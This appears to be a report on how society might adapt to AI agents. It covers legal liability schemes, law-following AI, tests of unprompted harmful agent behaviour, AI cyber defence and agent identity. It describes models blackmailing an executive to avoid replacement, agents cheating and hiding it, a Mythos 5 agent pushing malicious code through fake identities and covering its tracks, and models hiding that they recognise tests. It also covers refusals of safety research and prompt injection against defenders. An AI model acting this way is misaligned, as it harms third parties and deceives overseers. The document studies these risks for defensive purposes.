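6. A victim sues the A-corp and collects from its assets. The owner can normally lose only what they invested, but a court could go after their other property if they used the A-corp for fraud, mixed its money with their own or left it with too little capital. An owner who ordered the wrongdoing would have no protection.

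Thin identity follows from the registration, but Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect thick identity to emerge by itself, an argument they call the resource constraint thesis. An agent needs resources to pursue any goal, above all computing power, without which it can't run. If agents hold their resources through A-corps, an AI manager has a strong reason not to give broad permissions to a system with different goals, which might spend the money on something else or commit a tort for which the A-corp would pay. Managers that choose badly will run out of money. The A-corps that survive should therefore behave like single agents with coherent goals, and a court that takes their assets will make those goals harder to achieve. This mechanism doesn't require any of the AI systems involved to care about the law.

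The argument is clever because it avoids having to settle what an AI agent is. It is also a prediction about how an untested market would settle down. Competition removes a badly managed A-corp only after something has gone wrong, possibly harming a third party. Coherence also does not guarantee good behaviour, since a criminal gang can have a coherent goal.

### Objections to A-corps

Besides the complaint that software feels no fear or pain, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer the objection that A-corps might help an AI system prepare for a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it is powerful enough to do as it likes, by letting it build up wealth. They respond that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if those resources are held where courts can see and confiscate them. They add that lawful trade would give the AI something to lose, and that other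 A-corps would have reason to defend the legal system that made them rich.

That reply is persuasive for modest crimes, but the deterrence condition isn't met for crimes with larger gains. An A-corp with $1 million can lose at most $1 million, so even if tracing is certain, confiscation can't deter an act that would bring the AI system more than that, such as seizing power.

The other objection is that successful A-corps could come to own much of the economy and displace people. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that governments can tax them and redistribute the money, and that human voters can restrict what they do. This assumes that governments remain able and willing to tax A-corps that have become so rich.

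An agent with no assets is a harder case for the theory. The owner of an A-corp could start it with $500, or withdraw the profits every evening. A court might then make the owner pay, which threatens the owner but not the agent. In a footnote, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an owner could take all of an A-corp's assets and wind it up if the AI system's goals diverged from the owner's. They suggest that owners of profitable A-corps might prefer to let their AI systems spend some of the money on the systems' own goals, as a kind of salary. Requiring minimum capital or insurance seems a simpler way to protect victims, though insurance would pay them without taking anything from the agent.

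An agent could also operate outside the system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib compare an agent without an A-corp to a person without a bank account. They argue that sellers of computing power would rather deal with a registered customer they can sue, so a stolen copy of a model would struggle to buy what it needs to run. But they accept that market pressure won't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, agents can present false credentials, and some sellers prefer not to know who their customers are. They therefore want laws requiring agents to register before taking economically significant actions and businesses to check their credentials. Penalties for a business that fails to check might include shared liability.

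Such laws would hinder an unregistered agent that needs to buy things, but would have less effect on one that runs on its owner's computer, uses stolen computing power or rents it in a country with no such rules. An agent needs resources, but not necessarily lawful ones. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect countries to recognise each other's A-corps eventually, and admit that international coordination is slow. They also say they will discuss criminals who evade sanctions by switching identities, but none of the objections they answer deals with that problem.

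*Governing agentic AI* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan that challenges the idea of solving the problem with a new legal status. For two thousand years, she argues, nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents act for themselves, sometimes with no identifiable person responsible. She concludes that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real problem is enforcement. A-corps partly address her concern because each has a human owner on record, but the owner doesn't run the business and may be able to tell a court little about why it acted as it did.

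### Law-following AI

Another approach is to build agents that obey the law whether or not anyone would catch them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should impose a broad range of duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design agents that rigorously comply. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal within the law and refuse illegal orders. The proposal is mainly for high-stakes settings and for future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

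Government is their leading example. Officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, but a state staffed by agents without this restraint, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen", would lose that protection. Liability is a weak substitute there because legal immunities often shield the state and its employees from lawsuits. The proposal is otherwise meant to complement the liability of developers and users.

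Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current AI systems can read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could look up the applicable law, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis of the proposal, traces the proposed duty of AI agents to ordinary agency law, under which human agents must obey the law whatever their principals tell them.

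An agent built this way doesn't need the threat of a penalty to obey the law, so it matters much less whether anyone can trace it or it owns anything. But somebody still has to build it properly, and the threat of punishment may be needed to ensure that they do. Training an agent to refuse is also a capability-modifying intervention, so people who download the model could remove its obedience. A law that let only law-following agents work in government or banking would be closer to adaptation, since it would restrict where agents operate without changing those already in circulation.

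Existing law would also leave gaps even if AI agents obeyed it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful when AI systems take them at great speed or scale. For example, large numbers of sophisticated agents might learn to get around rules designed to stop human traders from manipulating markets. Many laws also depend on intent, so it may be unclear what an agent must do or avoid to comply.

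Knowing the law does little to help an agent that has the facts wrong. An agent that pays the wrong Harlow thinks it is settling a real debt, and one that takes orders from a thief with a stolen password may not be able to tell that the payment is fraudulent. Knowing the law may also do little to stop an agent from buying itself computing credit, which may break its company's rules without clearly being a crime. Designing agents to follow the law is more promising when they can tell from the act itself that it is illegal, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers or tricks an employee into revealing a password.

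## Experiments on harmful actions nobody requested

Teaching agents to obey the law is more urgent if they break rules unprompted as well as on someone's orders. Controlled tests are the most direct way to find out whether they do. Researchers give an agent an ordinary task, leave a harmful option open and count how often the agent takes it.

An agent might take the harmful option to finish its task, to prevent people from shutting it down, or to pursue an unrelated aim. The reason affects which adaptations would work. An operator can make cheating less attractive by setting achievable tasks, but that would do little about an agent with an unrelated aim.

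### The blackmail test

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, by Lynch and colleagues, set the pattern for these tests. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company and gave them harmless goals, such as promoting American industry. A model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%, with 100 runs per model.

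In that version the model was threatened with replacement, and the executive's plans for the company also conflicted with its goal. Lynch and colleagues tested the effects of the threat and the conflict separately. With neither, almost no model blackmailed the executive. With only the threat, models sometimes did, even when the replacement would pursue the same goal. An explicit instruction not to use employees' private affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it.

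Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was contrived and that they knew of no such case outside a test. The model learned of the affair and the deadline together, and it had almost no legitimate way to avoid being replaced. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that, as of December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the models it tested, only early signs of abilities linked to autonomy.

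### Reaching an assigned goal by forbidden means

Most of the 2026 tests involve technical work rather than office intrigue, and they provide good evidence that agents will break rules to finish a task. In July, AISI published results on what it calls cheating, which roughly means going outside the scope of a task to complete it. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and they often left it out of their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. Operators therefore have to check what an agent did to find out whether it cheated.

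A week later, AISI discovered a much more serious case in its own tests. It had done 122 runs with seven models to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. The agents had live internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of the runs.

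| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created several fake identities to pressure the person who reviewed changes. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

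The table gives a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but these figures are not very reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. The zero rate for the other models is also unreliable, because each was tested so few times. If AISI divided those 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has almost a 40% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs.

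AISI had not set out to study this behaviour, so there was no comparison condition. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even though they had all the instructions they needed. The prompt named several systems as out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not explain how agents could use the internet, so this was partly faulty delegation. But hardly anyone would regard inventing people to deceive a stranger as part of the job, so the deception was also a self-originated subgoal.

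Ordinary code review stopped the attack, as it might have stopped a human criminal. AISI admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor tests as they run. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) argues that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

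### The simulated supply-chain attacks

A supply-chain attack tampers with software to reach the people who use it. In September, AISI deliberately tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry one out unprompted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that AI models simulated the whole scenario, so nothing the agent did could reach a real system. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers. It also gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*.

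Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still attacked simulated internet targets, but only occasionally, so clear limits seem to reduce such attacks but not prevent them.

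Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. Asking is a useful safeguard only if a person is there to refuse, but Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

These rates count completed attacks, so they depend on both willingness and skill. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a later AISI test of ability alone, in which Astra took over a simulated company network in all 11 uninterrupted attempts and Sol never succeeded. Some of the gap between 29.2% and 6.3% may therefore come from attacks that Sol started but couldn't finish.

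OpenAI ranks the two models the other way round. In its tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office work. OpenAI has a product to sell, but both sets of results could be right. A model might stay within its limits during routine work but exceed them after repeatedly failing at a difficult hacking task. The office tests are probably more useful to a company deciding whether to let Astra handle its invoices. Open-source maintainers have more reason to worry about AISI's results.

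### Resistance to being stopped, and unrelated aims

The evidence that agents resist being stopped is thinner. The blackmail test is the clearest example, but it used one family of fictional scenarios and models that are now old. In July, the Mythos 5 agent covered its tracks and considered adopting a new identity after someone challenged it. Such behavior could make an agent harder to stop, but this agent was apparently still trying to finish its task. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox (the isolated environment it ran in) or attack AISI's systems. Self-copying tests measure whether agents can copy themselves to other machines, but not whether they would do so unprompted.

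There is even less evidence of AI agents acting on aims unrelated to their task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. A system with hidden aims might target safety research because the research could expose or change those aims. The study found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with some of the work. Refusals are a nuisance, but an operator can see them and reassign the work.

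A negative result from four models can't rule out hidden aims, especially in later models. Still, most of the misbehaviour in the 2026 tests served a goal that a person had set. That is moderately good news for adaptation, because an operator who knows an agent's goal can guess which shortcuts it might take and block some of them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If recognising the test caused this difference, the overall blackmail rate understates how often the model would resort to blackmail in a real situation.

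Researchers can't rely on a model to say when it suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it launched in April 2026. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, the model suspected a test but didn't write this down. Hiding the signs of a test is also difficult. When AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite AISI's initial countermeasures.

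A low rate of misbehaviour is therefore ambiguous, since it could result from better training or from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested but disagree about why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking targets it thinks are fictional. If this explains AISI's results, they overstate the danger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, as it had in July, that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where,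 when researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The comparison condition is evidence that the attacks were not an innocent mistake. The researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 also wrongly argued that targets were simulated, but never made the opposite error. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards letting the model carry on.

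The replications were simulations, so a model that doubted its target's existence was right, but it reached that conclusion for bad reasons, which would not protect a real person. Models have also made this mistake outside simulations, including in four incidents disclosed by Anthropic, which had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An agent may not stop even if a potential victim tells it "I'm a real person".

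### From test rates to real-world frequency

None of these percentages is an estimate of how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. A test usually puts the agent straight into a tempting situation, whereas in practice it would first have to get there:

share of runs with an attack = share that reach the situation × share that attack once there

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the transcript of the July attack, the model went on to launch the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. If an agent reached that point in only one of 43 runs, the attack rate over complete runs would be about 2%. For an agent that books travel or pays suppliers, nobody knows what share of runs would reach such a point. The share could be tiny, but over a very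 large number of runs it could still lead to many attacks.

Switching off safeguards raises the rates further above what the public would see. AISI switched them off to learn what a model attempts when nothing intervenes, and notes that the configurations it tested in July aren't commercially available. The results are therefore a poor guide to today's products, but they may better reflect the models society has to adapt to, since people can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. AISI found in 2026 that two recent downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, although similar skill doesn't imply a similar tendency to misbehave.

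Tests can also miss behaviour that appears later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use it widely as an agent. The most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while Anthropic was monitoring that use. Long tasks that involve other networked systems are hard to test in a day, and they also give an agent the most chances to find a shortcut.

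## Tests of AI agents as defenders

If tests before release miss some harmful behaviour, it has to be stopped while it is happening. One proposal is to use defensive AI agents that find weaknesses, detect harmful activity or respond to it. Unlike human defenders, these agents can work as fast as the agents they oppose.

Bernardi and colleagues list AI-enhanced cyber defence as an example of adaptation. In the UK, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department plan to use frontier AI to identify and respond to cyber risks nationally, according to Futurescot. Hugging Face used AI to help detect its intruders in July 2026. Some planning studies discuss sending specialised AI against a rogue system that has spread worldwide.

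AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes three uses for defensive AI: hardening systems before an attack, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. The evidence is strongest for hardening.

### What a defensive agent does

A defensive agent that guards a network goes through roughly five steps.

1. **Watching:** it collects logins, network traffic and the actions of other agents.
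2. **Recognising a pattern:** it compares these with known signs of attack, such as repeated failed logins, or with what each agent is supposed to be doing.
3. **Deciding:** it weighs the chance that the activity is harmful against the cost of interrupting it.
4. **Acting:** it might block an address, end a process, change passwords or cut a computer off from the network.
5. **Handing over:** it tells a person what it saw and did, so that they can extend the response or undo it.

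Security software has long automated some defensive work with fixed scripts. *COHORT* (2026) distinguishes these scripts from agents that plan, agents that learn by trial and error in simulations, and agents built on language models. Agents that learn by trial and error are hard to understand and to move to a new network. Those built on language models are more adaptable and can explain what they did.

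How defenders can detect a harmful agent depends on where the harm originates. An outside agent usually has to break in, which leaves traces such as failed logins. An agent that buys itself computing credit with its own company's money leaves no such traces, because it is using a payment tool it was given. Catching it requires comparing its actions with its assigned task. In IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*, JetStream Security, which sells such monitoring, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that tries to order computers. But the main tests of defensive agents use attackers that researchers told to break in, so they are a better guide to malicious use than to agents that cause harm without being told to.

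### Finding and patching software flaws

The largest test of automated patching was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked unattended for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. A system could prove a flaw existed by producing an input that triggered it, and then write a patch.

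DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% and patched 25%. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

That cost is per task, and DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle of these. Several teams could also complete the same task. The teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that they patched. This figure overstates what one system would cost, because seven systems searched for the same flaws and also found real ones that nobody had planted. The cost of one useful patch is probably between the cost per task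 and $8,300.

DARPA initially counted 18 of these real flaws. In *SoK*, an analysis of the final, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25, of which the systems patched 12. They also found that 16% and 21% of the patches from the two top-scoring systems were wrong. Two simpler coding agents, which the researchers ran separately on the same flaws, did worse. Experts who read their patches found that 38% and 46% were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Some of these patches stopped a program from crashing without fixing the cause, for example by limiting how often a faulty loop could run. Another made an image library produce the wrong colours along edges.

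One team submitted no wrong patches, possibly because it filtered its patches strictly and spent five minutes attacking each patched program before submitting. But it also submitted fewer patches than the leading teams.

Reliability mattered more than sophisticated methods. Three of the seven systems had severe stability problems, probably caused in two cases by a single program that needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used simple methods and ran without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

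Newer models find more flaws. XBOW, a company that tests systems' security by attacking them, found that Claude Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for flaws in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including a cloud setting that let an attacker impersonate other users.

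A patch protects nobody until someone installs it, which takes far longer than 45 minutes. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* reports that fixing a vulnerability takes an average of 252 days, while attackers start exploiting it in about five days. An official from a US health research agency told reporters that the average in health care is 491 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Even if AI wrote every patch instantly, a hospital would still have to test each one and find a time to restart its machines.

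### Ranges with active defenders

Patching happens before an attack. To test whether an agent can stop an attack in progress, researchers need a cyber range with a defender, and most ranges have none. As of July 2026, AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. GPT-6 Astra's complete takeover of a simulated company network is therefore weak evidence of how it would do against a well-defended one. AISI is building defended ranges.

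*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested defensive agents against an attacking agent, all built on Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker had an hour to capture "flags", markers hidden on the target computers, first with no defenders and then against defensive agents arranged in different ways.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6 computers | Flags captured, 30 computers | Cost of the model |
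|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | – |
| One agent on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18–21 of 30 | $10 (small network); about $2 (large) |
| One agent on every computer | 0 | 0 | $11; $63 |
| One agent controlling all computers | 0 | 0 | $2.81; $1.31 |

Guarding a single computer did little to keep the attacker out. In the small network, the defender secured one of the two web servers within five minutes, but the attacker used the same flaw to get in through the other.

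The defenders got the zeros on the larger network by blocking incoming connections on every machine, which left all the servers unreachable. The scoring counted only flags, so disconnecting the machines would have scored just as well. A company that defended itself this way would cut off its own customers. In another run, a defender blocked all connections before adding any exceptions and locked itself out.

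The defender had a smaller effect in a more realistic test on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised computers by 45%. On a military network, the attacker took all 16 computers without a defender and none with one. In both tests, the defender had a map of the network, administrator passwords and a 30-minute head start.

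A smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work, did as well as Opus 4.6 on the simple networks. An organisation can run this model without sending data to an outside company. On the corporate network, it spotted the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 but failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. Despite the early detection, the attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender.

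### Stopping the right target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested how four AI models decide what to do during a cyberattack. Each model handled 40 simulated incidents in which a criminal used phishing to steal a password and then tried to reach the company's data. The models could read logs, emails and alerts, and could isolate a computer, block a web domain or reset a user's account.

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they also acted against innocent targets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. The models took about four wrong actions for every ten right ones. They had looked up trustworthy evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their actions, depending on the model.

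GPT-5.2 typically first acted at step 4 of 15, and Sonnet 4.5 at about step 11. Waiting probably helped Sonnet avoid mistakes, but in 37.5% of incidents it took no action to contain the attack. Barnes's scoring did not penalise this inaction, although it would matter to the victim.

These models are no longer the best available, and newer ones may show more restraint. A 2026 benchmark from the security company Simbian tested frontier models on real records of network activity. SecurityBrief reports that the models still fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders.

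### False alarms when attacks are rare

Every incident in Barnes's test contained an attack. Most days at most companies contain none, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

Suppose a large company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which ten are harmful. A defensive agent catches 99% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones:

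share of alarms that are real = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 1%

A detector that is 99% accurate can still be wrong about 99 of every 100 tasks it flags if harmful tasks are rare. If it flags 1,000 legitimate tasks and ten harmful ones a day, and each takes a person ten minutes to check, the company needs 21 people checking flags for eight hours a day. If the agent blocks every flagged task without asking, it interrupts the 1,000 legitimate tasks to stop the ten harmful ones.

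False alarms outnumber real ones because harmful tasks are rare. If 1,000 of the 100,000 tasks were harmful, the same detector would raise 990 real alarms and 990 false ones. With only ten harmful tasks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.01% for about half the alarms to be real.

Adding a second check is usually easier than achieving a hundredfold improvement. Suppose another agent reviews the alarms, dismisses 95% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the real ones. That leaves about 50 false alarms and 9 real ones, which one or two people could go through in a day. This calculation assumes that the two agents' mistakes are unrelated, but two copies of one model might well be fooled by the same things.

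### Who has the advantage

A defender knows its own network, has the passwords, can change the system before anyone attacks and doesn't need to hide. An intruder has to avoid notice at every stage. If an intrusion takes five steps and the defender has a 30% chance of noticing each one, it has an 83% chance of noticing at least one.

Defenders can also get strong models before attackers if developers give them early access. That lead is shrinking, because downloadable models are now four to seven months behind frontier models in cyber skills, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A company that takes 252 days to fix a flaw could still be too late even if it received a strong model six months before its attackers.

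Attackers have an advantage because they can keep trying. If a defender stops 95% of attempted break-ins and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. An AI agent can make that many attempts in a morning. This is why it matters so much to detect intruders after a break-in, and why a company shouldn't rely on a single barrier.

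A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts a dangerous period in which AI exposes many vulnerabilities before some organisations can respond, then one in which defenders routinely use the same tools. Earlier automated hacking tools followed the same pattern. The forecast is reasonable for organisations that keep up, but those that don't would remain vulnerable.

### When the defender is the problem

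Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that when the same model runs both sides, any improvement in attack comes with a matching improvement in defence. But the two sides can also miss the same things. On the 30-computer network, the attacker never found the connection that led to the databases, so ten flags were safe even when nobody was defending them. A test like that can't show whether the defender would have noticed an attacker that did find the connection. A company can reduce this risk by testing its defender against several models and by using a different developer's model for the second check.

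An attacker can also manipulate the defender, which has to read emails and logs that the attacker may have written. Barnes planted instructions in this material. Crude commands rarely worked, but text that fitted the incident influenced every model some of the time. An attacker who could get the defender to disconnect the victim's most important server might not need to break it.

The arrangement that did best in the test ranges, a single agent with full control of 30 computers, is also the most dangerous if it is hijacked. It is cheap to run and fast, but whoever hijacks it controls all 30 computers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts, raises the question of who should monitor an agent that monitors other systems. One answer is to limit the agent's powers. A hijacked defender will do less damage if it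 can suspend a login but can't delete files.

Two automated systems could also escalate against each other. Imagine that a retailer's defensive agent mistakes a supplier's ordering agent for an attacker and blocks its address. The ordering agent has a five o'clock deadline, so it tries again from another address. The retailer's agent treats this as evasion and blocks the supplier's whole network. The supplier's defensive agent then detects the failed connections and blocks the retailer. Within a minute the two companies can't trade, even though neither was under attack.

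Participants in a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) worried about escalation and attribution (working out who is behind an attack). Each problem makes the other worse. For example, a defender that strikes back at the source of an attack may hit an innocent company whose computers the attacker has taken over. Confining defensive agents to their owner's systems would prevent this, and limiting how many connections they can block per minute would slow down a conflict like the retailer's.

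### Human approval and its cost

Asking a person before acting would prevent many mistaken responses, because the person may know that the strange traffic is a backup or that the suspicious computer runs an operating theatre. But the person needs more than an "approve" button. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. An AI agent can undermine the person's understanding by giving a confident account that they believe without checking.

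Approval also takes time. In the undefended ranges, the attacker captured its first flag after 22 minutes on one network and 29 on the other. An analyst who answers within five minutes would delay the defence only slightly, but one who is asleep or has 1,000 other alarms to check would answer too late to help. Attackers will probably get faster.

The sensible compromise is to let an agent act alone when a mistaken response would do little harm, and to leave more harmful responses to a person. The agent could pause a task for ten minutes or suspend one login, then call a person to decide whether to disconnect a server. Jared Phipps of JetStream compares shutting down everything to closing an assembly plant because one machine has a fault, and recommends isolating only the misbehaving agent. In the example with 100,000 tasks, 1,000 ten-minute pauses a day would be a nuisance, but probably tolerable.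 The compromise works less well where even a short pause is dangerous, as in a hospital or a power station. People there need to decide in advance which systems the agent may never touch.

### Who can afford it

The model can be cheap to run. The agent that defended 30 computers used $1.31 worth of computing in an hour, or about $11,500 for a year of continuous protection at that rate. Most of the expense is in connecting the agent to the company's systems and paying people to deal with what it reports. Federation of American Scientists participants thought that alert fatigue, compliance rules and integration costs were holding back defensive AI more than any technical limit.

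Patching systems are harder to run. Each finalist in DARPA's competition had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credit for language models, although none used it all. The teams have released their systems for free, but Zhang and colleagues point out that individual developers and small teams need something that runs cheaply on one machine. DARPA and its partner agency offered another $1.4 million in prizes for integrating the technology into software that critical infrastructure depends on.

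Banks and large technology companies can pay for all this and employ people to supervise it. A small hospital may not have anyone to install the patches it already gets. A volunteer who maintains widely used open-source software would be paying for a defence that mostly benefits other people. Subsidies make sense in such cases, and the Federation's policy options include funding defensive AI and giving technical help to state and local governments. The UK's plan for national defence could do something similar if it covers organisations that can't defend themselves. The NCSC sees a realistic possibility that, without better defences, critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

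## Identifying agents: technical designs and measured adoption

In the example of two companies whose automated defences cut each other off, the trouble began because the retailer's system couldn't tell that an ordering agent belonged to a supplier. An agent identifier might have prevented it. This is a verifiable credential that links an agent's action to a particular agent, operator or principal. A complete one would let the retailer establish four facts:

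- an AI agent, rather than a person, sent the request
- which of the supplier's agents sent it
- the agent was acting for the supplier and not for an impostor
- the supplier had allowed it to place an order of that size

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session with it. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one of them. A website may want to block that session without blocking everyone else who uses the model. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information such as the system's safety documentation, past incidents and links to any agent that created the instance. An aircraft's tail number similarly links to that plane's maintenance history.

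Anyone who receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that its stated author really issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Existing cryptography can help with all three, but it can't show whether the author is trustworthy or the information is correct. The information may be out of date, for example. OpenAI released several new versions of GPT-4, but as of April 2024 it hadn't updated the model's safety documentation since the first version.

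*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats linking an agent to a person or company as a separate step, called identity binding. Someone first checks the identity of the person or company, then connects it to the agent or its actions. The identity needn't be public, just as a car's number plate doesn't show the owner's name but lets the police look it up.

Chan, Wei and colleagues also discuss certification, in which an auditor or developer vouches for something about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how it handles confidential data. Certificates can mislead if nobody checks the claims. Their example is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

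### One signed request

A program that visits a website normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a line of text that any other program can copy. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a more reliable method. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, is now responsible for their draft and could still change it.

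Imagine that a travel company's agent checks fares on an airline's website.

1. **Key issue:** the travel company creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. **Signature:** the agent's software uses the private key to sign the airline's domain name, the directory's address, and the times when the signature was created and will expire. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours.
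3. **Check:** the airline's server, or a security company's server in front of it, fetches the public key and tests the signature. It treats the request as "unverified", rather than invalid, if it can't reach the directory.
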